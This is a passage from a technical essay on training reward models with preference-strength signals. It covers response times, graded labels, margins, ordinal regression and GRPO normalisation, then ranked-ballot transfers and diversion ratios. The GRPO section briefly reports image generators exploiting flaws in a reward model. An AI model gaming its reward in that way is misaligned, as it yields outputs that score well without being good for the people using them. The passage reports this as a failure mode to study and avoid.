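| ResponseRank, groups pooled | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the comparisons to match Bradley-Terry's results on the full data. Its accuracy in predicting choices was 4.4 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry's without noise, but only 1.4 points higher on the drift-diffusion data. Ranking everyone's response times together was worse than ignoring the times, because the fast groups then seemed to have strong preferences about everything.

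Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a simulated car, using the exact difference in reward between two clips as the strength signal instead of response times. ResponseRank usually led to better behaviour, but with only five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error. With ResponseRank, the final reward rose from 11.6 to 12.1 for a car merging into traffic but fell from 2,532 to 2,364 for a walking robot. These experiments show that an accurate measure of strength can help, but they don't test whether response times measure strength accurately.

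### Tests with real annotators

The test on language used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared 10,461 pairs of replies, with four judgements per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using several strength signals, and scored them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models:

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
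| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Using response times worked no better than using random numbers, and worse than using no signal. The gain from stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agreement worked best, but the name is slightly misleading because the measure also includes how strong annotators said their preferences were. A clear preference for one reply counted as 1, a slight one as 0.5, and preferences for the other reply counted as negative. If three annotators clearly preferred A and one slightly preferred B, the agreement was (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

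When ResponseRank inferred strength from annotator agreement, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so a developer who had to pay for them would need about 2.8 times as many in total. The extra information may not account for the whole gain, since Kaufmann and colleagues found little or no improvement when they trained a Bradley-Terry model using the same agreement scores as target win rates.

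### Reading, fatigue and caution

The response times recorded in MultiPref included reading the replies, rating them on several criteria and justifying the choice, as well as deciding between them, which may explain why they failed as a measure of strength. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement, the best available proxy for strength. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. A simpler task that timed only the choice might give better results, but nobody has yet shown this for replies from a language model.

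Echenique and colleagues can correct for reading time if it is the same for every comparison. If it varies and each annotator answers only once, their method doesn't separate reading time from the time spent deciding. They suggest treating text length as another feature that affects the drift, which is the rate at which evidence builds up, but length may only delay when evidence starts to build up.

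Tired or bored annotators may slow down, which makes their later preferences look weak, or start clicking without reading, which makes them look strong. Grouping comparisons by session as well as by annotator would help, but smaller groups leave fewer response times to compare. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref by annotator alone, 2% of comparisons were alone in their group and so provided no information about strength. That rose to 42% when they also grouped by length, using 32 categories.

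Differences in caution are harder to deal with. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats the boundary as depending on both the task and the person. Suppose the utility gap is 2.5, but the annotator is twice as careful as usual (b = 2) because the question is about medicine. The mean time rises from 3.9 to 8.0 seconds. A developer who assumed that b was still 1 would estimate the gap as about 0.9. If people take more care when more is at stake, estimates based on response times will be too low for the preferences that matter most.

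Caution also varies between people, and Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of b then approaches the lowest boundary in the population. A few annotators who click almost immediately could therefore distort the weights for everyone. Annotators who learned that fast picks count for more would also have a reason to hurry.

### Obvious or important

Agreement avoids the problem of reading time, but it can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. Two clear preferences for A and two for B score 0 under Kaufmann and colleagues' formula, the same as four ties. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that people may also disagree because a text is ambiguous.

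High agreement can be misleading too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without a real preference. They found that annotators' inconsistencies lean in particular directions, so averaging won't remove them. When the researchers excluded the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's measure of agreement may therefore depend heavily on which annotators it includes.

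Agreement and stated strength are also only loosely related. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this link on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators grade their preferences from slight to strong. When some annotators gave strong ratings, another annotator, whose rating was held back, was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to prefer the same reply. According to the paper, even this result can't show whether strong ratings reflect a larger gap in utility or a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

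The drift-diffusion model has the same limitation. The formulas above set the amount of random movement in the evidence to 1, so v is the utility gap divided by the noise. In the earlier example, correcting an obvious medical error was worth a hundred times as much as correcting an obvious typo, but annotators' typical error was also a hundred times as large, so the corrected reply won 99.3% of the time in both cases. If annotators are equally cautious about the two, with b = 1, then v is 2.5 and the average response time is 3.9 seconds in both cases. We therefore can't tell from win rates and response times that one correction matters a hundred times as much as the other.

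## Training reward models on graded preferences

Annotators can report strength of preference directly by marking the preferred reply as slightly better, better or much better. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores these grades because it depends only on d, the winner's score minus the loser's. To use grades, a developer has to change the loss, and each of the usual changes rests on a different assumption about what a grade means.

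### Five ways to use a grade

Suppose an annotator calls reply A slightly better than B, and B much better than C. The reward model currently scores each winner 1 point above its loser. The ordinary loss is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, which is −0.27 for both pairs. The slope is negative, so training lowers the loss by increasing d, and it does so equally for both pairs.

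One change is to subtract a margin, m, from the winner's lead in score, d, inside the logistic function. The loss becomes −log σ(d − m) and its slope σ(d − m) − 1. If m is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the slopes at d = 1 are −0.50 and −0.88. The winner has to be m points further ahead to get the same slope as it would without the margin.

Weighting multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade m, giving −m log σ(d), where d is the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. The slope of this loss is m(σ(d) − 1). At d = 1, the slope is −0.27 for a grade of 1 and −0.81 for a grade of 3 ("much better"). This has the same effect as including each "much better" record three times in the training data.

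A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability p, such as 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better". The loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − p, which at d = 1 is −0.02 for "slightly better" and −0.22 for "much better". Unlike the previous two losses, this one has zero slope at a finite gap, where the predicted win rate equals p. That gap is 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "much better".

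Regression uses marks for single replies. Suppose annotators gave A 4 out of 4, B 3 and C 0. The loss for a pair is

(r(winner) − winner's mark)² + (r(loser) − loser's mark)².

If we widen the score gap by raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's by the same amount, the slope is d minus the gap between the marks. The slope is 0 for A and B, whose score gap already equals their mark gap, and −2 for B and C.

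Ordinal regression assigns each grade a range of score gaps, from a lower cut-point a to an upper cut-point b, and learns the cut-points together with the scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues adapted this long-established statistical method to reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). If the gap between two responses' scores is d, the predicted probability of a grade is σ(b − d) − σ(a − d). The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and its slope with respect to d is 1 − σ(a − d) − σ(b − d). For example, if d is 1 and the current cut-points place "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5 and "much better" above 3, the slopes for those two grades are 0 and −0.88.

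| Loss | What the grade stands for | Slope, "slightly better" | Slope, "much better" | Gaps where the slope is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | −0.27 | −0.27 | None |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | A distance | −0.50 | −0.88 | None |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | A number of votes | −0.27 | −0.81 | None |
| Soft label of 75% or 95% | A win rate | −0.02 | −0.22 | 1.1 and 2.9 |
| Regression on marks | A distance | 0 | −2.00 | 1 and 3 |
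| Ordinal regression | A place in an order | 0 | −0.88 | 1, and none for the top grade |

### Distances, votes and win rates

Regression assumes that the step from 0 to 1 on the marking scale matters as much as the step from 3 to 4. But it gives the scores a fixed meaning, which comparisons can't do.

A margin is also a distance, but it works as a soft minimum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, justify it by adding random noise to both scores. The chance that the noisy gap exceeds m is then σ(d − m), and the loss trains the model to raise that chance. But an annotator who answers "slightly better" also means that the gap is too small for "better", and the margin loss doesn't use that information. If the model already scored A 10 points above B on such a pair, the margin loss would still widen the gap a little, while ordinal regression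 would narrow it. The two methods have identical slopes for "much better" in the table because the top grade has no upper cut-point, and the margin loss in effect treats every grade as if it had none.

Weighting changes the learned reward gap only when annotators disagree and their grades differ. Suppose they prefer the reply that mentions a pharmacist in 80 of 100 similar pairs, always calling it "much better", and prefer the other reply in 20, always calling it "slightly better". With weights of 3 and 1, the votes are 240 to 20, so the gap settles at log 12, or 2.5, compared with 1.4 without weights. If the split were still 80 to 20 but every judgment had the same grade, the gap would settle at 1.4 with or without weights.

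Of these methods, ordinal regression is the only one that uses just the order of the grades. It infers distances from how often annotators choose each grade at a given gap, assuming that their errors follow the logistic curve. The learned gaps are therefore in units of the annotators' error. If annotators always call the corrected typo "slightly better" and the corrected medical error "much better", the model can still learn different gaps for them, even though their win rates are the same.

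### Llama 2's margin

Meta used a margin loss to train the helpfulness reward model for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made over a million comparisons and graded each as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The developers tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0).

| Accuracy at picking the winner | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
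|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The grades carry information, since even the model trained without them was right far more often on the pairs with strong grades. But adding the grades to the loss raised average accuracy by only about half a point.

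The margin had a bigger effect on the scores. It pushed them toward two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. The developers had wanted larger score gaps between replies that differed more, but scores clustered this way poorly reflect how much replies differ. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores and suggested future work on calibration.

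Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This was a reasonable engineering decision if plentiful data supply the same information as the margin, which is possible because networks tend to score similar replies alike. But if the improvements were in accuracy, we can learn little from the decision about whether the margin improved the distances between scores.

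*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers also simplified the grades, treating the top two as the same and discarding pairs with weaker ones. Discarding those pairs can waste a growing share of the data. During Llama 2's development, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply as the model improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good replies.

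### Offsets in DPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell applied the margin in DPO, to the reward gap implied by the policy's probabilities. They call the margin an offset and set it to α log(winner's mark − loser's mark), where α is usually 1.

The logarithm compresses large differences. A difference of 1 mark gives an offset of 0, while a difference of 6 gives only 1.8. Differences below 1 give negative offsets (−2.3 for a difference of 0.1), which relax the loss for pairs that are nearly tied. The method therefore preserves the order of the differences but not their ratios. In a test on film reviews, training with the compressed offsets reached the same level of positive sentiment as training with the raw differences, but moved the policy less than half as far from its starting point.

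The benefit was largest when data were scarce. Amini and colleagues trained a small model to avoid toxic text, using scores from an automatic classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost by half while ordinary DPO barely changed it, but with 10,000 pairs the two methods were much closer. They also trained on human ratings of Reddit post summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. At five settings of output randomness, the offset method beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. With 100 test prompts, most of those figures are indistinguishable from an even split.

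### A matched comparison

Comparisons of regression and Bradley-Terry had usually used different data for each, so it was hard to tell whether the loss or the data caused a difference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by having the same annotators rate each of two replies from 0 to 4 and grade their preference between them as slight, ordinary or strong.

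Agreement on the raw grades was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar grades. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three grades were far apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose to 0.88, but largely because they had removed the disagreements.

The grades closely matched the differences between marks, with a correlation of 0.90, but they also showed preferences that the marks missed. When two replies had the same mark, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

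The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and scored them on RewardBench, a test of how often a model picks the better of two replies:

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by grade | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

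Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data hardly matters as long as the loss makes full use of it. The results fit that conclusion, but a score near 92 on about 3,000 test items has a margin of error of roughly one point, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The grades made even less difference in training policies with DPO. On Arena-Hard, plain, margin and weighted DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error close to 3 points. Reinforcement learning against their best reward model scored 85.0.

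The reward models differed more clearly in what their scores meant. The regression scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the best Bradley-Terry model's scores, which had no fixed zero point, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### Why finer labels help

In their theory of soft labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues assume that the average of the labels annotators would give a pair of replies equals the share of the population that prefers reply A. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

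Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If the only labels are 1 (A is better) and 0 (B is better), 80% of annotators will answer 1. If 0.5 is also available, 60% could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5. If 0.25 and 0.75 are added, 20% could answer 1 and 80% could answer 0.75. The average is 0.8 each time, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01. A model trained on the finer labels therefore has the same average target, with less noise in the labels.

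The researchers prove that finer labels of this kind leave the expected loss unchanged and never increase its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The proof also covers DPO. In experiments comparing exact shares with five, three and two levels, finer labels produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But real annotation never provides the exact shares, so these experiments don't show that people's grades satisfy the assumption.

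To make the assumption more plausible, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that reply. But nearly everyone prefers the reply without the typo, so an annotator who followed this instruction would have to give it the strongest label, the same one as for the corrected medical error, and the grades would no longer show which preference is stronger. If annotators instead use "slightly better" in its everyday sense, a soft label of 75% gives the typo a gap of 1.1 and the medical correction a larger one. These labels are more useful as measures of strength, even though they wrongly predict how many people would prefer each reply.

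### Learning the cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margins, weights and soft labels in earlier methods are arbitrary. Their ordinal regression learns the cut-points, but the developer still chooses how strongly to penalize large cut-points, and this choice helps determine the overall size of the gaps. They prove that without the penalty, if every training pair falls in the range for its grade, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the best solution is infinitely large.

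Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The version with the same cut-points in both directions had the best average score in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Methods using margins, weights or soft labels had the best average in four of the other five, so the advantage is modest.

Predicting the grade is a more relevant test. On validation data, the model chose the exact grade out of seven about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On a separate test set of 448 pairs, these figures fell to 30% and 73%. About 22% of the preferences in HelpSteer2 average out to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference, so always guessing a tie would come within one level about 55% of the time. The model does better than that, but by less than the 85% figure alone suggests.

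The researchers also took models trained with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted cut-points to their finished scores. The resulting predictions were within one level only 37% to 49% of the time, which is worse than always guessing a tie. This may be because the procedure moved the cut-points without rescaling the scores. The result is therefore only weak evidence that those models had learned nothing about strength.

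Afsharrad and colleagues also report a dramatic reduction in serious mistakes. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong reply higher 433 times, by an average of 3.8 points. Ordinal regression did so 282 times, by an average of 0.5 points. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but their sizes are hard to compare because the two models score on different scales. The researchers trained every model for eight passes through the data, and the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores keep growing with longer training, while the penalty on cut-points limits the gaps in ordinal regression.

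### Separating strength from noise

Win rates show only the ratio of the gap between two responses to the annotators' typical error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* investigates whether grades could separate the gap from the error. Its main loss is −log σ((d − m) / q), where d is the reward gap between the two responses, m is the margin for the grade, and q is a noise scale for the prompt. Dividing by q makes the loss less sensitive to d on noisy prompts without changing the target gap, m.

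Suppose we know the margins and the value of (d − m) / q for several pairs of replies to the same prompt. The paper proves that these determine the noise scale q unless we can give each reply a number so that every margin equals the difference between the two replies' numbers. For example, if the margins are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 4 for A over C, the numbers 4, 3 and 0 reproduce them, so q remains unknown. If the highest available margin is 3, the margin for A over C is also 3. No set of numbers then reproduces all three margins, so q can be calculated.

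Most prompts in real datasets have only one pair of replies, so the researchers can't apply the theorem to them. Instead, they train a network to predict q from features of the prompt and limit its output to between 0.5 and 2. They acknowledge that the predicted q may reflect other sources of error as well as annotators' noise.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 and had a separate reward model compare its replies with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts:

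| Method | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 54.8% |
| Fixed margins, adjusted for length | 56.6% |
| Fixed margins, adjusted for length, with learned noise scale | 65.3% |
| SimPO, which ignores grades | 58.9% |

For a 1-billion-parameter model, fixed margins alone gave a win rate of 50.6%, so grades by themselves helped little. A method that didn't use grades did better. The learned noise scale accounts for most of the gain, although each result comes from a single training run.

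### When training divides by the spread

Even a reward model with perfect distances is useful only if the next stage of training preserves them. Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula for how hard training pushes each reply, called its advantage:

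advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Two replies to one prompt might have rewards of 0 and 10, while two replies to another have rewards of 0 and 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 5 in the first group and both 0.05 in the second.

| Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | −1 and +1 | −5 and +5 |
| 0 and 0.1 | −1 and +1 | −0.05 and +0.05 |

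*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two replies, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A difference one hundred times as large therefore gives the same result.

Larger groups preserve the ratios between reward gaps within a prompt, but they still limit how negative a reply's advantage can be. With rewards of 2, 1 and −3, the ibuprofen replies have advantages of 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. If the dangerous reply scored −99 instead of −3, its advantage would only fall to −1.41. In a group of n replies, every advantage lies between −√(n − 1) and √(n − 1).

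GRPO doesn't divide the penalty for leaving the starting policy, so dividing the rewards also changes the balance between the two. Shrinking the rewards by a factor of 5 has the same effect on that balance as multiplying β by 5. In the example, the prompt with the larger difference gets an effective β a hundred times higher than the other, so the penalty restrains the policy most where the choice matters most. If a developer had collected strengths in a common unit across prompts, the division would remove that unit.

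### Dropping the division

A 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The two methods maximise different quantities even when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p across prompts, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, a small improvement on a prompt with a 99% success rate therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on a prompt with a 50% success rate.

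*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), for example, found that GRPO made models overconfident when they predicted random outcomes, and that removing the division fixed this. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and one reply predicts it with 80% confidence and another with 95%. Each reply's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The 95% reply scores 0.17 higher when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it doesn't, so it scores 0.14 lower on average. With the division, each win or loss counts as 1, so training favours the 95% reply because it wins 80% of the time.

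Reward models trained on comparisons are also noisy. If all the replies to a prompt are about equally good, the differences between their scores are mostly error, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies that error. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" and reports that it led image generators to exploit flaws in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of replies with a Bradley-Terry style reward model for text, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Part I* (2025), a study of training for reasoning, found that removing the division helped when rewards were tightly bunched, as on easy problems.

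Some 2026 systems have adopted the change. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) dropped the division after a test showed that this raised its main measure by 0.06 on average. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also dropped it, but its rewards don't come from human comparisons. An AI model writes a weighted list of requirements for each prompt, and another judges whether a reply meets each one fully, partly or not at all. The system combines these judgments with an overall mark and automatic checks, so the sizes of the differences between rewards depend on weights that an AI model chose.

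There are also reasons to keep the division. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses it to make rewards comparable across tasks, which is sensible if the rewards' units are arbitrary. Removing it can also seriously hurt performance when a reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained with ordinary GRPO to use software tools produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time. Without the division, this fell to 0%, although accuracy was nearly the same.

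Two compromises preserve some of the distances between rewards. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each prompt's own mean but divides by the spread of the whole batch. If a batch contained only the two prompts above, the advantages would be about ±1.41 and ±0.014, which preserves the ratio of 100 to 1. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) sets a minimum for the divisor in one phase of training. With a minimum of 0.4, rewards of 0 and 0.1 would give advantages of ±0.125 instead of ±1. This keeps small differences from being exaggerated but does not help with large ones, so rewards of 0 and 10 would still give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1,000.

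### What accuracy can't detect

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred reply has the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it stays the same if the scores change but their order doesn't. For the ibuprofen replies, scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 get all three pairs right, and so do scores of 2, 1 and −3, but a policy trained on the first set would give the dangerous reply far more often.

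In one experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved training labels by one level, in some runs altering every label. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. They present this as robustness, since the learned cut-points can absorb a consistent shift. It also means a developer couldn't use the benchmark to tell whether annotators had graded too generously.

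Llama 2's developers broke accuracy down by grade, which is a partial improvement. They argue that accuracy matters most when the replies clearly differ, and the breakdown shows whether a model's mistakes fall on those pairs. But a model could pick every winner among the "significantly better" pairs and still give them smaller score gaps than the "slightly better" pairs.

To check the distances, a developer needs held-out evidence of their size, such as grades, stated prices or people's choices between whole models. Grades are the cheapest to collect, but a developer can't use them to check distances beyond the top of the grading scale.

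## Second choices and where support moves when an option is removed

The transfer pattern for an option is how its supporters would divide among the remaining options, or choose nothing, if it were removed. Suppose 100 people like reply A best. If, without A, 60 of them would take B, 30 would take C and 10 would take nothing, the transfer pattern for A is 60%, 30% and 10%. A developer couldn't work out this pattern from a reward model's scores, even if the model had learned exactly how far apart the three replies are for the average user.

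A fallback choice is different from strength of preference. Here are three users with made-up utilities, all of whom like A best:

| | A | B | C | Choice without A | Utility lost without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 10 | 9 | 0 | B | 1 |
| Second user | 10 | 1 | 0 | B | 9 |
| Third user | 10 | 0 | 9 | C | 1 |

The first two users have the same fallback, but the second loses nine times as much by taking it. The first and third lose the same amount but move to different replies. So we can't work out the size of a user's loss from their fallback, or vice versa.

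### Following ranked ballots

Some of the best records of fallback choices come from elections in which voters rank the candidates. Under the single transferable vote, which Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scottish councils use, voters number the candidates in order of preference. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is just over 1/(S + 1) of the votes when there are S seats. If nobody reaches it, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice who is still in the running. A ballot with no such choice becomes non-transferable. Officials also transfer a winner's surplus votes, which in Scotland and Northern Ireland means passing on ballots at a fraction of their value.

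The 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives is a simple case, with one seat and three candidates. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, set out how many people cast each kind of ballot:

| First choice | Begich next | Palin next | Peltola next | Nobody next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich (53,810) | – | 27,070 (50%) | 15,478 (29%) | 11,262 (21%) |
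| Palin (58,974) | 34,078 (58%) | – | 3,659 (6%) | 21,237 (36%) |
| Peltola (75,787) | 47,407 (63%) | 4,647 (6%) | – | 23,733 (31%) |

Officials eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,265 votes to 86,044. We can work out from the other rows what would have happened on the same ballots if someone else had dropped out. Without Palin, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446. Without Peltola, he would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,621. Begich had the fewest first choices but would have beaten either rival head-to-head, and nobody could have known this from the first choices alone.

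### Transfers between parties

Real vote transfers can be extremely lopsided. *2022 Assembly Election* (Barry, 2022) reports 199,199 transferred votes in that year's election to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Of these, 29,950 came from candidates of Traditional Unionist Voice, a party that wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Two other unionist parties received most of those votes, with 22,801 (76%) going to the Democratic Unionist Party and 3,940 (13%) to the Ulster Unionist Party. Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, received 25.

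Transfers changed who won a seat in six of the 18 constituencies. In Strangford, which elects five members, an Alliance candidate who came seventh on first preferences won a seat, while a Traditional Unionist Voice candidate who came third did not.

In Ireland, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael were long-standing rivals before they entered government together in 2020. RTÉ's *Count data shows huge scale of transfers between FF and FG* (2024) used partial results from the 2024 general election. Once the last Fine Gael candidate was out, almost 60% of the party's transfers went to Fianna Fáil, while 46% of Fianna Fáil's transfers went to Fine Gael. Fewer than 2% of the two parties' transfers went to the Greens, their partners in government. Little (2026) reports in *The general election of November 2024 in the Republic of Ireland* that about 30% of voters whose first preference was one of the two parties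 chose the other next, compared with 40% who stayed with their own.

These figures come from counts, so they measure second choices slightly imperfectly. A candidate's pile may include ballots transferred from another candidate in an earlier round, and ballots can only move to candidates still in the running. Researchers can avoid both problems by using the individual ballots. Ballot Box Scotland's *LE22* used ballot data from the 2022 Scottish council elections to find which party people chose next after their first. In wards where both parties stood, 50.4% of Green voters chose the Scottish National Party (SNP) next, and 40.1% of SNP voters chose the Greens. Only 2.5% of SNP voters chose the Conservatives next.

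Other voters were much less predictable. Labour opposes Scottish independence, but in wards where all five main parties stood, 25.3% of its voters chose a party that supports independence next, while 36.5% chose another party that opposes it. Ballot Box Scotland therefore warns against assuming that a losing candidate would have received a similar party's votes if that party hadn't stood. For example, a candidate who lost by 800 votes would need at least 80% of a similar party's 1,000 votes to catch up, or 90% if the rest went to the winner.

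### What a transfer shows about strength

A ballot that ranks A first and B second transfers to B when A is eliminated, whether the voter liked B almost as much as A or could barely tolerate B. The 76% transfer from Traditional Unionist Voice to the Democratic Unionists shows that Traditional Unionist Voice supporters largely agreed on their next choice, but not how much they liked it or how sorry they were to lose their first.

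Blank rankings are even harder to interpret. Across 1,070 Scottish council elections with almost 5.5 million ballots, McCune and Naber found that 58% of voters ranked fewer candidates than there were seats, and only 13% gave a complete ranking. Voters may find long rankings difficult, have no preference among the remaining candidates, or worry that a lower ranking will help someone they don't really support. McCune and Naber point out that nobody can distinguish these reasons using the ballots alone.

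The researchers estimated how much the blanks matter by assuming that people who stopped ranking would have continued like those who began their ballots the same way. We can try this on the Alaskan ballots, where 64% of the Begich voters who named a second choice chose Palin. If the 11,262 who named nobody had divided the same way, Peltola would still have won, by about 95,400 to 93,200. Palin would have needed about 73% of them to win. In the Scottish elections, filling in the blanks like this changed who won 3.5% of the seats. When the researchers instead gave the strongest loser the next place on every incomplete ballot that didn't already rank that candidate, the winner changed in 20% of seats. The 3.5% figure is more believable, but people who stop ranking may well differ from those who continue.

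### Diversion ratios

Economists study the same movements among customers. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio from product A to product B as the fraction of customers leaving A after a price rise who switch to B:

D(A → B) = customers B gains / customers A loses.

Competition authorities use these ratios to judge mergers. If the company that makes A buys the company that makes B, it can raise the price of A and still keep the customers who switch to B. A higher diversion ratio gives it more incentive to do so.

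Few people abandon a shop over a small price rise, so the UK's competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if the shop closed. Their answers may give a different diversion ratio (the share of departing customers who go to a particular competitor) than a price rise would. Suppose shop A has 100 customers. Sixty would pay up to $1 extra to avoid switching to B, and 40 would pay up to $10 extra to avoid switching to C. If A raises its price by $2, the first 60 leave and the diversion ratio to B is 100%. If A closes, all 100 leave and the ratio is 60%. Only customers with a weak preference for A leave after the price rise, so comparing rises of different sizes could show how strongly customers prefer A as well as where they would go, while a closure shows only where they would go.

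Using well-known car sales data, Conlon and Mortimer found that the estimated share of buyers who would switch to none of the other cars was about 30% lower when based on second choices than when based on a small price rise. A price rise drives away the most price-sensitive buyers, who are probably more willing to go without.

### Why logit divides support in proportion

Someone who knows only the current shares needs a model to predict a transfer pattern. The simplest is the logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry from two options to any number. Each option has a score r, and when A, B and C are all available,

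P(B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))).

If A disappears, its term drops out of the denominator and the other scores stay the same. Write s(A), s(B) and s(C) for the original shares. Since these are proportional to the exponentials, B's new share is

s(B) / (s(B) + s(C)) = s(B) / (1 − s(A)).

To get the diversion ratio, we subtract B's old share and divide by the share that A lost:

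D(A → B) = [s(B) / (1 − s(A)) − s(B)] / s(A) = s(B) / (1 − s(A)).

*Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) gives the same formula, in which A's supporters divide among the other options in proportion to how popular those options already are.

Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and all of A's supporters would take C if they couldn't have A:

| | A | B | C |
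|---|---|---|---|
| Current shares | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Logit prediction without A | – | 60 | 40 |
| Actual result without A | – | 30 | 70 |

The logit model predicts that B wins comfortably, but C actually wins, and by a larger margin than the model predicted for B. More data on first choices from the same three options wouldn't correct the mistake, because the model already fits those shares perfectly.

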